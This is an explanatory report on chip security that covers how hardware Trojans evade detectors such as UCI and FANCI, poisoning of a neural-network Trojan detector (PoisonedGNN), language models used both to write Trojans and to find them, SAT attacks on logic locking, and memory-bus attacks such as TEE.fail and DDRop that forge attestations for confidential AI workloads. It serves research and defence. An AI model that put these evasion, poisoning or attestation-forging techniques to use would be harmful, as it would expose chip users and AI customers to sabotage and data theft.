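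A year later, a group that included two of UCI's inventors defeated it. Sturton, Hicks and colleagues, in *Defeating UCI*, showed that a dormant Trojan does not have to leave behind a pair of wires that always agree. One of their circuits computes

*f* = (*a* AND *b*) OR (*t*₁ AND *t*₂ AND … AND *t*ₙ),

where *a* and *b* are normal inputs and the *t*s are the trigger. In ordinary use, at least one *t* is 0 and the output is simply *a* AND *b*. When every *t* is 1, the output is stuck at 1.

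If an attacker builds this circuit in the obvious way, one wire inside it carries *a* AND *b*. That wire has the same value as the output in every test, so UCI flags the logic between them. Sturton and colleagues rearranged the gates so that no internal wire carries *a* AND *b*. The circuit still gives the right answer in every test that lacks the trigger, but with enough tests the two wires in every pair differ at least once, so UCI rules out every pair and flags none of the logic. A computer search of small circuits found 2,317 that evade UCI in this way, the smallest with two gates.

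The group then used the technique to put a backdoor in the Leon3 processor. A program that executed a certain instruction twice in a row gained full control of the machine. The change added a net 12 lines to the design, and the processor passed the official certification tests for its type. UCI did not flag the backdoor, though the researchers had to add one use of the trigger instruction to the test programs. An attacker could avoid this step by choosing an instruction the tests already used.

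More thorough testing makes UCI easier to evade, because each extra test can only remove signal pairs from the list of suspects. Engineers who improved their tests to catch more mistakes would also have removed more Trojans from that list.

### FANCI, VeriTrust and DeTrust

Two tools from 2013 tried to correct this weakness. FANCI, from Columbia University, does not depend on the engineers' tests. It estimates how much each input of a circuit affects the output, and flags wires that have very little effect. The measure, called a control value, is the fraction of combinations of the other inputs for which flipping the given input changes the output.

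For an ordinary AND gate with two inputs, the control value is 1/2. For a circuit that waits for one pattern of *n* bits, flipping a bit matters only if all the other bits already match, so the control value is

1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

A trigger that compares 24 bits has control values of about 1 in 8.4 million, which is very unusual for legitimate logic. This creates a dilemma for the attacker, because a rarer trigger is easier for FANCI to detect.

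*VeriTrust*, by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, builds on the observation that attackers usually give a Trojan its own trigger inputs, which the circuit doesn't need for its normal work. The tool records which input combinations occur during testing and ignores the rest. If an input then has no effect on the result, it may belong to a trigger. Both tools flagged every Trojan in Trust-Hub, a public collection that researchers use as a standard test.

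In 2014 the VeriTrust group defeated both its own tool and FANCI with a method called DeTrust. FANCI examined only the logic between one set of memory elements and the next, which is the work a chip does in a single clock cycle. DeTrust spreads the trigger over many cycles while keeping the complete trigger as rare as before. If a Trojan checks for a 64-bit pattern four bits at a time and stores each result, each bit has a control value of 1/8 in its own small comparison, the same as an input of an ordinary four-input AND gate.

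DeTrust evades VeriTrust by mixing trigger signals with normal ones, so that no input serves only the trigger. Every input then affects something during the tests, so VeriTrust flags none of them. Designers could extend both VeriTrust and FANCI to follow signals over several clock cycles, but the number of combinations to examine grows quickly with each added cycle.

The Trojans in these experiments stayed dormant until a rare event triggered them, and the three tools searched for signs of this. The gradual wear that Heidary and Joardar designed into ordinary adders has no trigger, so the tools would have had no such signs to find.

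### Detectors that learn from examples

Attackers may be able to get around any fixed rule, so engineers have trained neural networks on circuits with and without Trojans, because a program that learns from examples might recognise Trojans that no rule describes. The shortage of examples is a serious problem. Trust-Hub contains only 106 Trojans, according to *NETLAM* (2026), while the number of possible Trojans is practically unlimited. A detector that does well on Trust-Hub may have learned only what those Trojans look like.

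Machine learning can also help the attacker. *ATTRITION* (2022) used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to design Trojans that evade existing detectors. NETLAM uses large language models to find vulnerable places in a circuit and write new Trojans for them. It is meant to give defenders more varied examples to test against, but a saboteur could use the same method.

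The detector can also contain a model backdoor. In PoisonedGNN, an attack from 2023, the attacker tampers with the training examples for a neural network that analyses circuits, so that those containing a certain small, harmless piece of circuitry are always labelled "clean". The network learns this association, and the attacker can later hide a Trojan by adding the same piece to the infected design. The piece does not change what the circuit does, so ordinary tests do not reveal it.

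This attack fails if the detector's owner controls the training data. But engineers often download examples that others have published, and someone who can insert a Trojan in a third-party block can probably publish circuits too. A company that relies on a learned detector therefore has to trust the detector's training data as well.

### VeriChat and the planted Trojan

The language models in *VeriChat* instead act as an assistant that answers an engineer's questions from a library of 28,221 papers and runs existing verification programs on a design. In the demonstration described earlier, the assistant found a Trojan that leaks an encryption key through a status light. The Florida researchers had planted the Trojan themselves, and details of the test made it much easier to find than a real one.

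Some of the seven extra memory elements that VeriChat counted had names such as "trojan_armed". A saboteur would choose less revealing names, and seven extra elements would be hard to notice among the many in a larger block. VeriChat then wrote a simulation that fed the circuit the exact three bytes of the trigger, which were visible in the uploaded code. A Trojan designed with DeTrust's method would have spread those bytes over logic that also served the circuit's normal functions.

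VeriChat's answers to general questions are also not reliable enough to use unchecked. In a test of 40 questions, a human expert who did not know which system had written each answer judged 87.73% of VeriChat's factual claims correct. This was more than 23 percentage points better than any commercial chatbot tested, but as Help Net Security notes, about one claim in eight was still wrong. VeriChat ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5, so a version with a newer model might do better. *TrojanWhisper* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2026) also evaluates how well language models without special training find Trojans.

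The last step in the demonstration, a formal check, was the most promising. The engineer, or in this case the language model, writes a rule that the circuit must obey. A program then searches for any sequence of inputs that breaks the rule within a set number of clock cycles. VeriChat needed three attempts to write a suitable rule, which required the status light to stay off for eight cycles after the trigger. The program soon found a violation.

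This rule included the trigger, but a simpler rule that the light must never come on would have worked without it. A formal check can therefore find a rare trigger that random testing would take centuries to reach. Someone still has to think of the right rule, and the trigger has to occur within the number of cycles the program can search. If the Trojan instead leaked the key through tiny delays in the block's normal output, the circuit would still obey the rule about the status light, and the check would miss the leak.

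## Logic locking and the attack that recovered its keys

Logic locking is meant to keep a foundry from understanding the design it manufactures. A foundry without that understanding can still damage the design, but it cannot easily aim a Trojan at one function. The designer adds gates to the circuit, with extra inputs for a secret key, and sends out only the locked design. When the finished chips come back, the designer loads the key into tamper-proof memory on each one. With a wrong key, a chip gives wrong outputs for at least some inputs.

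Roy, Koushanfar and Markov first proposed logic locking in 2008 to stop foundries from copying designs or making extra chips to sell, according to *host 2015 paper and code online*, a blog post by researchers who later broke the technique. *Functional Analysis Attacks on Logic Locking* (Sirone and Subramanyan, 2018) adds malicious design changes to the threats that locking should prevent.

In the simplest lock, the designer cuts a wire and inserts an XOR gate whose inputs are the wire's signal and a key bit. The gate passes the signal on unchanged if the key bit is 0 and inverts it if the bit is 1. With 128 such gates there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible keys, far too many to try. Real encryption of the circuit's signals would take up too much of the chip, so designers relied on simple gates like these and on the number of possible keys.

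### How the SAT attack works

*Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms* (Subramanyan, Ray and Malik, 2015) showed that an attacker can recover the key without trying the keys one by one. The attacker needs the locked netlist, which a foundry can reconstruct from the layout, and a working chip with the key already loaded. The key stays hidden inside the chip, but the attacker can feed the chip inputs and record its outputs.

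The rest is a job for a SAT solver, a program that finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that there are none. The attacker describes two copies of the locked circuit that share the input *X* but have different keys, *K*₁ and *K*₂, and asks the solver to satisfy

*C*(*X*, *K*₁, *Y*₁) AND *C*(*X*, *K*₂, *Y*₂) AND *Y*₁ ≠ *Y*₂,

where *C*(*X*, *K*, *Y*) means that the circuit turns input *X* into output *Y* under key *K*. Any solution contains an input on which two keys disagree. The attacker gives this input to the working chip and adds the answer to the formula, which rules out every key that would have answered differently. Then the solver looks for another such input. Once it proves that none exists, all the remaining keys make the circuit behave in the same way, and any of them will unlock the chip.

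Take the circuit

*y* = ((*a* XOR *k*₁) AND *b*) XOR *k*₂

with the correct key 00, so that a working chip computes *a* AND *b*.

| Key (*k*₁*k*₂) | Output for *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | Output for *a* = 0, *b* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 |

The working chip outputs 1 for *a* = 1, *b* = 1, which leaves keys 00 and 11. An attacker who tried *a* = 0, *b* = 1 next would learn nothing, because both keys give 0. The solver avoids that input because it looks only for inputs on which the remaining keys give different outputs. The chip outputs 0 for *a* = 0, *b* = 0, which leaves only key 00.

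One answer can eliminate a large share of the keys, however many there are, so the attack saves more queries when the key is long than it did in the four-key example, which took two. Zhong and Guin (2022), in *Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking*, found that the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to key length, while the number of keys doubles with every added bit.

Subramanyan, Ray and Malik tested six locking schemes on a total of 441 circuits and recovered the key in 418 of them, or 95%. None of the six schemes was safe, and the attack worked even when the lock made the circuit 50% larger. Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues say in *Security analysis of Anti-SAT* that the attack broke every existing scheme within a few hours, and *NNgSAT* (2020) gives a time of minutes or hours for most schemes.

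### Defences that made the solver slow

One small circuit in the 2015 tests was harder to unlock than much larger ones. In their tutorial *Logic Locking*, Guin and Subramanyan (2019) trace this to a large tree of AND gates, which outputs 1 for only one pattern of inputs. Defenders began to add such trees on purpose.

The locking scheme in *SARLock*, by Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues, compares the chip's input with the key and flips the output when the two match, unless the key is correct. Each wrong key therefore makes the output wrong for exactly one input, and each input exposes only one wrong key. An attacker could need up to 1.8 × 10¹⁹ queries to find a 64-bit key. Xie and Srivastava (2016) proposed Anti-SAT in *Mitigating SAT Attack on Logic Locking*. It gets a similar effect from two complementary blocks that feed an AND gate, whose output is always 0 when the key is correct.

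The drawback is that a wrong key now has almost no effect on the chip's output. If a pirate loads a random 64-bit key into a chip with SARLock, the chip fails on one input pattern in 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which most customers would never notice. A saboteur at the foundry can also study the circuit almost as if it had no lock.

It is hard to avoid this trade-off. Suppose every wrong *k*-bit key gives wrong answers to a fraction *ε* of all inputs. If the attacker tries *N* random inputs on a working chip, the number of wrong keys that still fit all the answers is, on average, about

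2ᵏ(1 − *ε*)ᴺ.

With a 128-bit key and errors on 1% of inputs, the expected number of wrong keys that still match the correct chip's answers falls below one after about 8,800 inputs. A lock that causes noticeable errors in a wrongly keyed chip therefore reveals enough to identify the key after a modest number of queries. The designer can still make it hard to calculate the key from those answers. *Late Breaking Results* (2024) describes this second family of defences, which add lookup tables or small blocks of reprogrammable logic so that the solver takes longer on each query.

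Many designers combined SARLock with an older lock that causes more errors. Shen and Zhou's *Double DIP* defeated this combination by using the solver to find only inputs that eliminate at least two wrong keys at once. SARLock alone has no such inputs, so the attack bypasses it and recovers the older lock's key. AppSAT, another attack from 2017, runs the ordinary SAT attack for a while, then tests its current key on sample inputs. If the outputs look right, the attacker stops and accepts a key that may be wrong on very few inputs.

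An attacker can also remove the lock, because SARLock and Anti-SAT leave the original circuit intact beside it. *Provably-Secure Logic Locking*, by Yasin, Sengupta and colleagues, describes how. For SARLock, the attacker finds the comparator by following the wires from the key inputs, then deletes it. For Anti-SAT, the attacker calculates how often each wire carries a 1. An AND of *n* independent signals, each of which is 1 half the time, is 1 with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the lock's gates stand out, much as a rare trigger does to FANCI. The attacker then fixes the lock's output at 0.

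Without removing the lock, an attacker can load any wrong key, find the one input for which that key produces a wrong output, and add a small circuit that corrects the output.

### Stripped functionality

Yasin, Sengupta and colleagues responded with stripped-functionality logic locking (SFLL), which builds an error into the circuit itself, so an attacker who removes the lock is left with a faulty design.

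Sirone and Subramanyan give the example of a circuit with four inputs that outputs 1 if *d* is 1 or if at least two of *a*, *b* and *c* are. The designer changes the circuit so that it wrongly outputs 0 for one input pattern, *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0, *d* = 1. A separate restore unit compares the input with the key and flips the output when they match, so the key 1001 corrects the error.

A more general version changes the output for every input pattern that differs from a *k*-bit key in exactly *h* places. There are *k*!/(*h*!(*k* − *h*)!) of these patterns, so a 64-bit key with *h* = 2 gives 2,016, a tiny fraction of the 2⁶⁴ possible patterns. Changing the output for more patterns makes a stolen circuit less useful but also helps the SAT attack.

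The researchers said SFLL would thwart "all known and anticipated attacks". It increased the area of large circuits by 8% and their power use by 5%, and slowed them by 0.5%. The researchers also had a locked Arm Cortex-M0 processor manufactured, and NYU Abu Dhabi's *First Chip Resilient to Hardware-Level Threats* names GlobalFoundries' Singapore plant as the maker.

Sirone and Subramanyan broke SFLL the next year. The designer must build the secret pattern into the altered circuit, and in the example the gate that detects it receives *a* and *d* directly but *b* and *c* through inverters. Anyone who finds that gate can read off the key, 1001. Finding it in a real circuit is harder because design software rearranges the gates, so the attack searches for it by its behavior. In the simplest version of SFLL, raising any given input from 0 to 1 can either only turn the gate on or only turn it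 off, whatever the other inputs are. Most gates in an ordinary circuit don't have this property for so many inputs at once.

The attack defeated 65 of 80 locked circuits. For 58 of them, it produced a single candidate key from the netlist alone, so the attacker did not need a working chip. For the other seven, the attacker could use a working chip to find the right candidate.

In 2019 Guin and Subramanyan concluded that no published locking scheme was known to be secure. They proposed a stricter test, borrowed from cryptography, in which an attacker chooses two circuits, receives a locked version of one, and has to guess which it is. With a good lock, the attacker would do no better than chance. In *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020), Tan, Karri and colleagues found serious gaps in how researchers had evaluated their own locks, so they organised teams of attackers and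 defenders.

### Can the attacker get a working chip?

Defenders reply that the SAT attack assumes too much. Besides the netlist, the attacker needs a working chip and access to its scan chain, the test wiring that engineers use to set and read the chip's internal memory elements. The scan chain lets the attacker query one small piece of logic at a time. Without it, the attacker can observe only the chip's outer pins, where the effect of an input may appear many clock cycles later or not at all.

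This is a good argument when the chip is custom military hardware, which is not sold publicly and whose owner can load the key at a guarded site. It is much weaker for a commercial accelerator, because a foundry employee can buy one.

Blocking the scan chain is more widely useful. Guin and Subramanyan describe a design that lets a factory test the chip without the key, then stops anyone reading the memory elements once the key is in place. It needs about 5,200 extra gates for a 256-bit key. With a 128-bit key, it added 0.8% to the area of the largest test circuit and 7.8% to a smaller one. But researchers have since adapted the SAT attack to search for input sequences that work through the chip's outer pins, and Zhong and Guin list three attacks on locks that protect the scan chain.

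The reply also does not cover attacks that use only the netlist. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017) reported recovering a significant fraction of the key bits from eight large locked circuits without a working chip. Because the memory that holds the key is easy to recognise, a dishonest foundry could also add a Trojan there that leaks the key after the owner loads it.

### Newer locks and attacks

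*Revisiting Logic Encryption* (Karn, Mankali and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that don't need a working chip as the main threat by late 2025. One of these, OMLA, uses machine learning to guess key bits from the circuit's structure. Another, SCOPE, sets a key bit to 0 and then to 1, has design software simplify the circuit each time, and compares the results. This works because a wrong bit often leaves redundant logic that the software removes. MuxLink recovered up to 100% of the key bits in locks that hide which of two wires is the real one.

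GNN-RE is a neural network that recognises what parts of a circuit do, such as adding numbers. It works even when the circuit is locked, and it does not look for the key. This matters more for sabotage than for piracy, because a saboteur only has to know roughly where to put the Trojan.

Karn and colleagues propose encrypting the circuit's structure instead of adding locks to it. They rewrite the circuit with only two types of gate, record each gate as a 0 or a 1, encrypt the string with AES and turn the encrypted string back into gates. A second circuit corrects the scrambled circuit's outputs. Their tests covered only attackers without a working chip. In the published construction, a wrong key can only leave an output correct or invert it, so a working chip's outputs for a single input would be enough to find a key that works.

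SCONE, another scheme from 2025, was meant to strengthen SFLL by adding *m* inputs to a circuit that has *n*, which would raise the number of possible patterns from 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ. Saha, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) showed in *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking* that the new inputs add no patterns, because they are XORs of the old ones. For example, if a circuit with inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ gains *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ and *x*₂ XOR *x*₃, only eight of the 32 patterns of five bits can occur.

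When SCONE computes the extra inputs on the chip, an attacker with the netlist can also work out the XORs from at most *n* well-chosen test inputs. Saha and colleagues did this for every circuit they tried, including a Cortex-M0. The attack recovers the encoding, not the key, but the encoding was SCONE's main addition. Saha and colleagues suggest replacing the XORs with a less regular function, which withstood the attacks they tested.

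### Locks on neural network accelerators

Accelerators are well suited to locking because their designs are valuable and foundries make them by the thousand. *REDACTOR* (2025) hides part of an accelerator in reprogrammable logic, which the owner can configure after manufacture. But a saboteur can also use the lock itself in an attack.

*Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which a foundry makes more chips than the designer ordered and loads a carefully chosen wrong key into the extra ones. In locks that resist the SAT attack, each wrong key corrupts only a few inputs, so the foundry can look for a key whose errors fall on one kind of image. The researchers found such keys by treating the key as part of the neural network and training it. On their largest accelerator, accuracy fell by 74%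 for the chosen class of images and by 1.7% on average for the other classes.

The circuit in these chips matches the design file, so comparing the two under a microscope would not reveal the attack. However, the foundry has to sell the chips through unofficial channels, and official customers are safe from this attack if the designer loads the correct key into every chip. *The Impact of Logic Locking on Confidentiality* (2025) cites an inspection of a locked processor, MiGV, which found that wrong locking keys could also make the processor leak encryption keys.

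Locking can also tie a neural network to particular accelerators, so that a stolen copy is useless elsewhere. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models. It rearranges some of the model's weights, and a small circuit in the accelerator uses the key to shuffle intermediate results into the matching order. It locks the few values that affect the model's answers most, then mixes them together so that an attacker cannot restore most of the performance by guessing a small part of the key.

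With 7,168 key bits, LLA added less than 0.1% to the computation. Wrong keys made all four test models unusable, while an older method that only flips the signs of values caused little damage in most tests. The best attack returned at most 38% of the locked values to their original positions when the researchers locked 8,192 of them, and up to 86% when they locked 256. When they used sign flips instead of shuffling, the attack recovered every key bit for one of the models.

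Each attack ran for at most two hours on one workstation, which is not much for a company or government that wants a valuable model. Li, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough computing power could train a replacement for the locked part. They also assume that nobody can extract the key from the accelerator, so a Trojan that leaked the key would let an attacker unlock the model.

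## Secure enclaves and the TEE.fail attack

Logic locking fails if someone can read the key stored in the chip. Secure enclaves also depend on a stored key, but they are meant to hide a customer's data from the machine's operator rather than a chip's design from the foundry. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), one party runs the chip, its maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* says the uses include training private AI models, protecting encrypted chats and processing confidential cryptocurrency transactions.

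### Memory encryption and attestation

Intel's first enclaves, called SGX, protected single programs. Its newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A server usually runs many virtual machines under a hypervisor, the software that divides the hardware among them. The cloud provider controls the hypervisor, so the processor has to keep the hypervisor out of protected memory.

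The processor refuses the hypervisor's requests for protected memory. It also encrypts data on the way to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back, so in principle someone who taps the wires between the processor and the memory gets only encrypted data.

The customer still needs evidence that the machine has a working enclave, and attestation provides it. As Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor*, the machine records its state and the protected software, then signs the record with an attestation key derived from a secret in the chip. The chip's maker issues a certificate for that key. The customer checks the signature and the certificate before sending any data. Anyone who obtains an attestation key can therefore sign such a record for a machine with no protection.

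AI work usually involves a second chip, such as Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres. The H100 has a confidential mode and can attest to its own state, but the software that loads the model and sends work to it runs on the host processor. In confidential mode, this software runs in a protected virtual machine, checks the GPU's attestation and encrypts the traffic between the two chips. If the virtual machine is not really protected, the operator can read a user's prompts before they reach the GPU. Most accelerator enclaves depend on the host processor in a similar way. Wang, Huang and colleagues reviewed 51 designs in *SoK* and found that 42 relied on an enclave in the host processor.

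### Why equal data looked equal

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed *TEE.fail*, an attack that records the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot, and a second-hand logic analyser, which records digital signals. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system, which the server's operator already does.

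The interposer records only encrypted data. Its value to an attacker comes from the type of encryption, AES-XTS, which is deterministic. If *P* is a block of data, *A* its address in memory and *K* the key, the memory receives

*C* = *E*(*K*, *A*, *P*).

While the encryption key stays the same, writing the same data to the same address always produces the same *C*. An observer can't decrypt *C* but can tell when the same value is written there again. This reveals little about a block that could contain any of 2¹²⁸ values. But if a program only stores one of 16 known values at an address, an observer who has seen all 16 in encrypted form can recognise each one when it appears again. Software that signs messages often looks up entries in a small table, and the secret signing key determines which entries it uses. The researchers could recover the signing key by recognising those entries.

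Intel's older enclaves for personal computers did not have this weakness, because their encryption also depended on a value that changed with every write. The same data therefore looked different each time. But the processor has to store and update these values and protect them from tampering. For example, a 7-byte counter for every 64 bytes of data would take up 56 MB in a 512 MB protected area, but 112 GB in a 1 TB one. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up this protection to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

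A software update cannot reverse that decision, because the encryption circuit is part of the processor. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for better hardware. One reason is that Intel has discontinued the older design, partly because of performance. Developers can rewrite software so that it doesn't produce recognisable patterns, but The Hacker News reports that this is likely to be expensive.

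### Running GPU work without protection

The researchers recovered the key that certifies an Intel server's attestations, even though Intel's system rated the server as fully up to date. With this key, they could sign a false attestation for any SGX program or TDX virtual machine, on any computer.

On AMD servers, TEE.fail recovered signing keys that belonged to a program inside a protected virtual machine. These were the customer's keys, not AMD's attestation key. AMD had added ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading the encrypted data, but this does not stop someone who taps the wires.

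The Intel key was also enough to defeat Nvidia's confidential mode. The researchers attacked dstack, a tool from the company Phala for running applications in TDX virtual machines. They ran a notebook program and a language model's user interface without enclave protection, and both passed Nvidia's attestation with a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer. A properly protected virtual machine would have refused that attestation, but the forged Intel attestation made it look as if such a machine was running. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* quotes the researchers' explanation that the virtual machine is the trust anchor for Nvidia's scheme.

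A customer in this position would send private prompts to a machine whose operator could read them and change the answers. When the researchers published the attack, there was no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory.

TEE.fail also attacked Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million that uses SGX to keep transactions private. All its validating computers shared one master key, so compromising one exposed the whole network's private data.

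### WireTap, Battering RAM and DDRop

TEE.fail was one of four attacks on the memory connection within a year.

| Attack | Disclosed | Memory type | What the interposer does | Enclaves affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 2025 | DDR4 | Records traffic | SGX |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | SGX, SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Records traffic | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
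| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Blocks writes | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |

WireTap exploits the same deterministic encryption as TEE.fail, but on older servers. Battering RAM uses an interposer that costs about $50 and behaves normally while the server starts and checks its memory. A switch then makes the interposer redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, according to its developers' website, quoted in The Hacker News (2025). The attacker can corrupt the encrypted data or replace it with an older copy.

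DDR5, the memory in current servers, blocks this kind of redirection. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) found another way to make the processor use old data. Their interposer, built from $159 worth of parts, makes the memory module discard a write and suppresses the error message. The old data stays in memory and still decrypts correctly. Intel and AMD left out the counters that would let the processor tell whether data is the latest version, a property called "freshness".

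On TDX, the researchers used DDRop to overwrite the record of the software a virtual machine had started with. The processor then signed a false attestation with its own key, so a virtual machine containing a back door could pass as a trusted one without anyone stealing a key. The researchers could also switch a victim's virtual machine into debugging mode, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, and copy its memory in readable form. Intel's optional integrity mode would prevent the debugging attack but not the false attestation. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP as more limited.

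### AMD flaws that need no interposer

Several 2026 attacks on AMD's EPYC server processors did not require opening the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a flaw that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April. When an EPYC server starts, a small security processor fills in a table of who owns each page of memory. The motherboard's firmware sets how the chip routes data to memory and is supposed to lock these settings afterwards. AMD's security model treats this firmware as untrusted, but relied on it to apply the lock.

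The researchers' firmware left the settings unlocked and routed the security processor's writes so that they never arrived. The table therefore stayed uninitialised, but the server reported a successful start. The hypervisor could then read and change protected memory and forge attestations. The attack worked every time, and AMD issued patches for three generations of processors.

Those patches did not prevent further attacks. XCA's *Mior* (2026), from the same research group, describes an attack that redirects the security processor's writes to a device the attacker controls. The team used a graphics card because it could return the written values, which the security processor seems to read back as a check. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the attack gave access to a virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. A sabotaged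 accelerator could presumably be used instead of the graphics card, but the attacker would still need control of the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware.

Skyfall, which researchers at ETH Zurich and Google published in the same week, needs only control of the hypervisor. It recovers data left in the processor's cache, and in a test it obtained a disk-encryption key. AMD planned to give server makers updated platform firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Fixes for embedded chips were to follow, so owners of edge devices with those chips have to wait longest.

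A flaw disclosed in May 2026 is harder to repair. AMD gives each version of its security firmware a different attestation key, so that a key stolen from an old version won't work for a new one. The chip starts with a root secret, *s*₂₅₅, and repeatedly applies a one-way function *H*:

*s*ᵢ₋₁ = *H*(*s*ᵢ).

Firmware version *v* uses a key derived from *s*ᵥ. A thief who has *s*₁₀ can calculate *s*₉ but not *s*₁₁, because nobody knows how to run *H* backwards. However, a thief who has *s*₂₅₅ can calculate every other secret.

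Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract *s*₂₅₅ from processors of the Milan generation, the first with SEV-SNP. The secret is stored in fuses, tiny circuit elements that the factory sets permanently. AMD had prevented software from reading these fuses but not from altering them, so Shen and Qin altered them and worked out the secret from the effects. An attacker who has done this to a chip can forge its attestations for every firmware version, including those AMD has not yet released, so installing an update would not make that chip trustworthy again.

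AMD's bulletin that month (AMD, 2026) listed further flaws in the security processor and SEV-SNP, and covered EPYC Embedded chips as well as server processors. In January, The Hacker News (2026) had reported StackWarp, which lets a malicious host run its own code inside a protected virtual machine. AMD accepted responsibility for fixing all of these flaws.

### Can an edge operator accept the vendors' limits?

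AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) offers no mitigations for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP is not meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope. Both companies gave the same answer about DDRop.

This position is defensible in a data centre, where guards and locked rooms protect the hardware and the enclave only has to keep out software. It is less satisfactory for customers who bought the enclave because they did not trust the provider. The Battering RAM paper (KU Leuven, 2025) points out that maintenance staff or a government could get physical access and leave no trace.

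One response is to have the operator prove which machines it manages. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors. The customer checks that the identifier in the attestation matches the certificate, a step that adds about 5 milliseconds. This stops attackers from passing off a server in their own workshop as one in a guarded data centre. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors.

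Such a certificate would be of limited use for a camera on a pole. It would show that the camera belongs to the city, but it would remain valid after a thief had opened the case. Sakurai assumes that the attacker cannot physically reach the organisation's machines. This is reasonable for a bank's servers, but physical access is the main threat to an edge device.

An edge operator who expects thieves therefore can't accept the vendors' exclusion of physical attacks. However, the published interposers don't immediately threaten most edge devices, because they were built for servers with plug-in memory modules. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that owners of ordinary phones and laptops need not worry about DDRop. Memory soldered to a circuit board or stacked on the processor is harder to tap.

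But enclaves on edge devices often provide less protection. TrustZone, the enclave technology in most Arm-based phones, isolates protected memory from other software but does not encrypt it. Wang and colleagues found that many of the accelerator enclaves they reviewed also lacked memory encryption and could not resist physical attacks. Someone who tapped the memory of such a device could read the data directly.

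The operator can at least limit what a thief gains from one device. Secret's shared master key was a mistake that a company with ten thousand cameras could easily repeat. If each camera has its own keys and the company accepts attestations only from a list of known chips, it can remove a stolen camera from the list. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists. The lists do not protect the AI model, however, because cameras of the same type usually share the same model.

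### Probing edge chips through the back

Edge devices also use programmable chips, which load their circuit from a configuration file when they start. Manufacturers usually encrypt this file because it can contain an accelerator and the neural network it runs, but an attacker can try to read it after the chip decrypts it. In most fast chips, the transistors face down towards the package and the bare back of the silicon faces up. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so an attacker with suitable equipment can observe the transistors through the back while they switch.

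AMD published two bulletins in 2026 about this kind of attack on its 7-series chips. *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* confirms that an attacker could recover readable configuration data from an encrypted file. *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* covers designs that replace part of the chip's circuit while it is running and do the decryption in the chip's programmable section.

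The attacks require the chip itself and equipment that laboratories use to find manufacturing faults, so an ordinary thief could not carry them out. A competitor might still consider an accelerator design worth the expense. AMD placed both attacks outside its threat model and told customers at higher risk to consider tamper-detecting cases, protective coatings or potting (filling the device with hard resin). These measures add expense for the operator and make the device harder to repair.

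In November 2026, AMD announced chips with some of this protection built in. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes three versions of the Versal AI Edge Gen 2, a chip for running AI in devices. AMD bonds a second piece of silicon to the back of the first. This second piece covers the whole surface and contains sensors that detect physical attacks, and the chip won't start if someone removes it. Improved detectors also respond to sudden changes in the supply voltage, which attackers use to make a chip skip a security check. Researchers in Berlin used this method in 2021 to extract keys from the security processor in AMD's EPYC chips.

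AMD says "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof" and the protection covers only specified attacks. Its product page does not link to a list of those attacks. The first samples are due in the second half of 2027, so no outside laboratory has been able to test the design. Earlier back-side shields, such as the one the French research institute CEA-Leti presented in 2017, were expensive and custom-made. A company can develop its product on the standard Versal chip, which has the same layout of connections, and switch to the protected one later.

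A shield on the processor does not by itself protect the wires to the memory. ServeTheHome reports from the 2026 Hot Chips conference that AMD's Versal Premium Gen 2, which belongs to a different product line from its server processors, can encrypt memory with rolling counters that block the reuse of old data. The server processors lack this protection, and DDRop exploits its absence. Evidently AMD can build the protection and offers it where customers expect physical attacks.

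### A malicious maker

Even an enclave with no known flaws depends on the honesty of the company that made it. Sakurai notes that the maker knows either the attestation key or the secret it is derived from. A dishonest maker could therefore sign a false attestation for any machine, without needing an interposer or a software bug. A government that can give the maker secret orders could get the same result.

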